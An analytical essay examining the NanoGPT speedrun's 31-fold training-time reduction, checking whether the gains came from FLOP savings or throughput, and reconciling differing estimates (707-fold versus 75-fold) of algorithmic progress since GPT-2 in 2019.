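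The evaluation organisation METR (2026) classified 77 speedrun records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, with help from an AI coding tool. The record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Fairly simple changes accounted for a factor of 21. The first 20 records mostly applied already published techniques, so much of the contest repeats progress the field had made since 2019.

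Gundlach used AI models to estimate the tokens and FLOPs of successive records, and sorted the records by whether they reduced FLOPs or raised throughput, which METR didn't do. He found that gains other than FLOP reductions sped up training only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest, so required FLOPs must have fallen about 28-fold. In a parallel contest for a 350-million-parameter model, the reductions in training time and FLOPs differed somewhat more.

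A factor of 1.1 looks too small given some of the individual records. Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, made training 9 percent faster without changing the training recipe. METR credits a record that adopted FlexAttention, a library for attention kernels, with a 30 percent speedup. If both were throughput gains, these two alone would give a factor of 1.4. Either later changes reduced throughput, or part of the FlexAttention gain came from doing less arithmetic.

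Savings from skipped attention are easy to misclassify. Later speedrun records limit attention in most layers to the previous few hundred tokens, which saves FLOPs that the 6ND rule omits. In the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 15 percent to the FLOPs. An analyst who uses 6ND will record the saving as a throughput gain, because the same nominal FLOPs are processed faster, while one who counts attention will record it as a FLOP saving. This choice can shift the result by up to a factor of 1.15, which is more than the factor of 1.1 in dispute.

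### Testing the 1.1-fold figure

An early record provides a direct test because its documentation gives the number of tokens. According to the copy of that documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, this version reached a loss of 3.2818 after 5 billion tokens, while llm.c had reached 3.2847 after 10 billion. The model was about the same size, so the required FLOPs fell by half, from 7.4 × 10^18 to 3.7 × 10^18. The changes included a higher learning rate, a different learning-rate schedule and rotary position encoding, none of which makes a chip faster.

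For later records, the running time alone limits how much throughput can have contributed. The llm.c baseline performed its 7.4 × 10^18 FLOPs in 2,700 seconds. Eight H100s at their 16-bit peak could have performed 2.1 × 10^19 in that time, so the baseline's MFU was 35 percent. If 75 percent is about the highest utilization a run can reach, throughput can have risen at most 2.2-fold since the baseline, and FLOP savings must account for the rest of the speedup.

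| Run | Time | Speedup | Throughput gain | FLOP saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c baseline, 2024 | 45 min | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record in January 2025 | about 3 min | 15 | at most 2.2 | at least 7 |
| Record in late 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19 | at most 2.2 | at least 9 |
| Record in March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31 | at most 2.2 | at least 14 |

Two corrections roughly cancel. Record holders ran the network's output layer in 8 bits, which slightly raises the throughput ceiling, and counting attention raises the baseline's MFU to 40 percent, which leaves less room for improvement. By this estimate, FLOP savings account for at least 77 percent of the 31-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale. That supports the direction of Gundlach's finding but can't confirm the 1.1 figure, since a twofold throughput gain would also fit.

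His figure implies that the later models needed far less text than the baseline. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, each training step in late 2025 covered 262,144 tokens. At 1.1 times the baseline's throughput, a run of 2 minutes 20 seconds has time for about 2,200 such steps, or some 570 million tokens, compared with the baseline's 10 billion.

The baseline, llm.c, was already well tuned, so there was little throughput left to gain. It included fused kernels and FlashAttention from the start and reached an MFU of 55 percent on A100s. On eight H100s it processed 3.7 million tokens per second, whereas Schwartz, in *scaling gpt2*, reached about 3 million with the same model after a series of optimizations. A network this narrow also has small matrices and spends much of its time on memory-bound operations, so an MFU of 75 percent is probably out of reach.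 A contest that started from a poorly tuned implementation would have shown a much larger throughput gain, even if it ended with the same code.

The speedrun also leaves out the main reason developers work on throughput. Gundlach suggests that much of this work is valuable because it makes larger models possible, but a model with 124 million parameters fits easily on one chip. Nobody has to split it across thousands, and the chips training it only need to exchange gradients. The factor of 1.1 therefore describes two years of work on a small, well-tuned program. Between the 2019 run and the 2024 replication, utilization improved by a factor of 1.9 to 4.0.

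### Why one total is 707 and the other 75

A METR footnote cites two estimates of the total gain since 2019. The economist Parker Whitfill gets 707-fold and Gundlach gets about 75-fold, but both find that FLOP-efficiency has grown 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

The totals measure different quantities over different periods. The factor of 75 almost certainly comes from dividing $50,000 by $672, which gives 74. It is the fall in the cost of training the 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 2024, including the effect of cheaper computing. METR describes the factor of 707 as a speedup in running time on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. It therefore excludes the effect of cheaper chips, and it appears to include the gains from the speedrun.

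Rough arithmetic brings the totals closer together. Dividing the 64-fold fall in cost by the hardware factor of 5.4 leaves a 12-fold gain on fixed hardware by 2024. Multiplying that by the speedrun's 31 gives about 370, within a factor of two of 707. The figure is higher starting from the smallest GPT-2, because its replication matched the original's HellaSwag score with a tenth of the tokens that GPT-2 is thought to have used, while the larger model's replication needed about a third. Using that factor of 10 raises the product to roughly 1,250, so 707 lies between the two results.

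Multiplying by 31 assumes that the speedrun's gains carry over to a larger model, and nanochat's results suggest that many do not. Although nanochat borrowed from the speedrun, it trained only 7.9 times as fast as the 2024 replication on the same number of H100s. Its developers accept a change only if it works for networks of different depths, which rules out tricks that suit one model. For a model of GPT-2's full quality, the gain measured on fixed hardware was 94-fold by January 2026.

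The number format probably explains much of what remains. FLOP-efficiency growth of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year amounts to 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Dividing 707 by that leaves a throughput gain of 17- to 26-fold, far more than the 2.1- to 4.5-fold rise in utilization between GPT-2 and nanochat. An analyst who imagines running the 2019 recipe in FP32 on an H100 can count a gain of up to 15-fold from the switch to 16 bits, the ratio of the chip's 16-bit peak to its FP32 peak. That gain doesn't appear in the cost account because the TPU v3's 420 trillion FLOP/s was already a 16-bit peak.

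Either treatment is legitimate, but multiplying the 707 figure by a hardware trend that also includes the move from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores would count that move twice. The 75 figure already includes cheaper computing, so it shouldn't be multiplied by any hardware trend.

The agreement on 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year is also weaker than it looks. Gundlach gets his rate by spreading a 28-fold fall in required FLOPs over seven years, which gives 1.61-fold a year. But the contest took 22 months, and over that period the same fall is about 6-fold a year. Using seven years makes sense to the extent that the baseline represents a 2019 recipe and the contestants were catching up on published research. METR's classification supports this for the early records, but a third of the later ones introduced new ideas.

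The speedrun's rate also excludes gains from better training text, which the contest rules hold fixed. If Gundlach adds a factor of 10 for the text and how developers use it, the total rises to about 300-fold and the yearly rate to 2.2-fold. The nanochat account gives 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, including gains from better text. This matches the speedrun's rate but covers more kinds of change, so the two results don't confirm each other.

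A third comparison has the same problem. For models trained with about 10^18 FLOPs, the earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year, which Gundlach calls a suspiciously close match to the speedrun's rate. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8-fold. He suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants tuned their code too closely to the benchmark.

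Gains in the speedrun look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller model. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the techniques probably won't work at larger scales. Because the contest starts with a transformer and fixes its size, it can't show either of the two large scale-dependent gains, which came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's.
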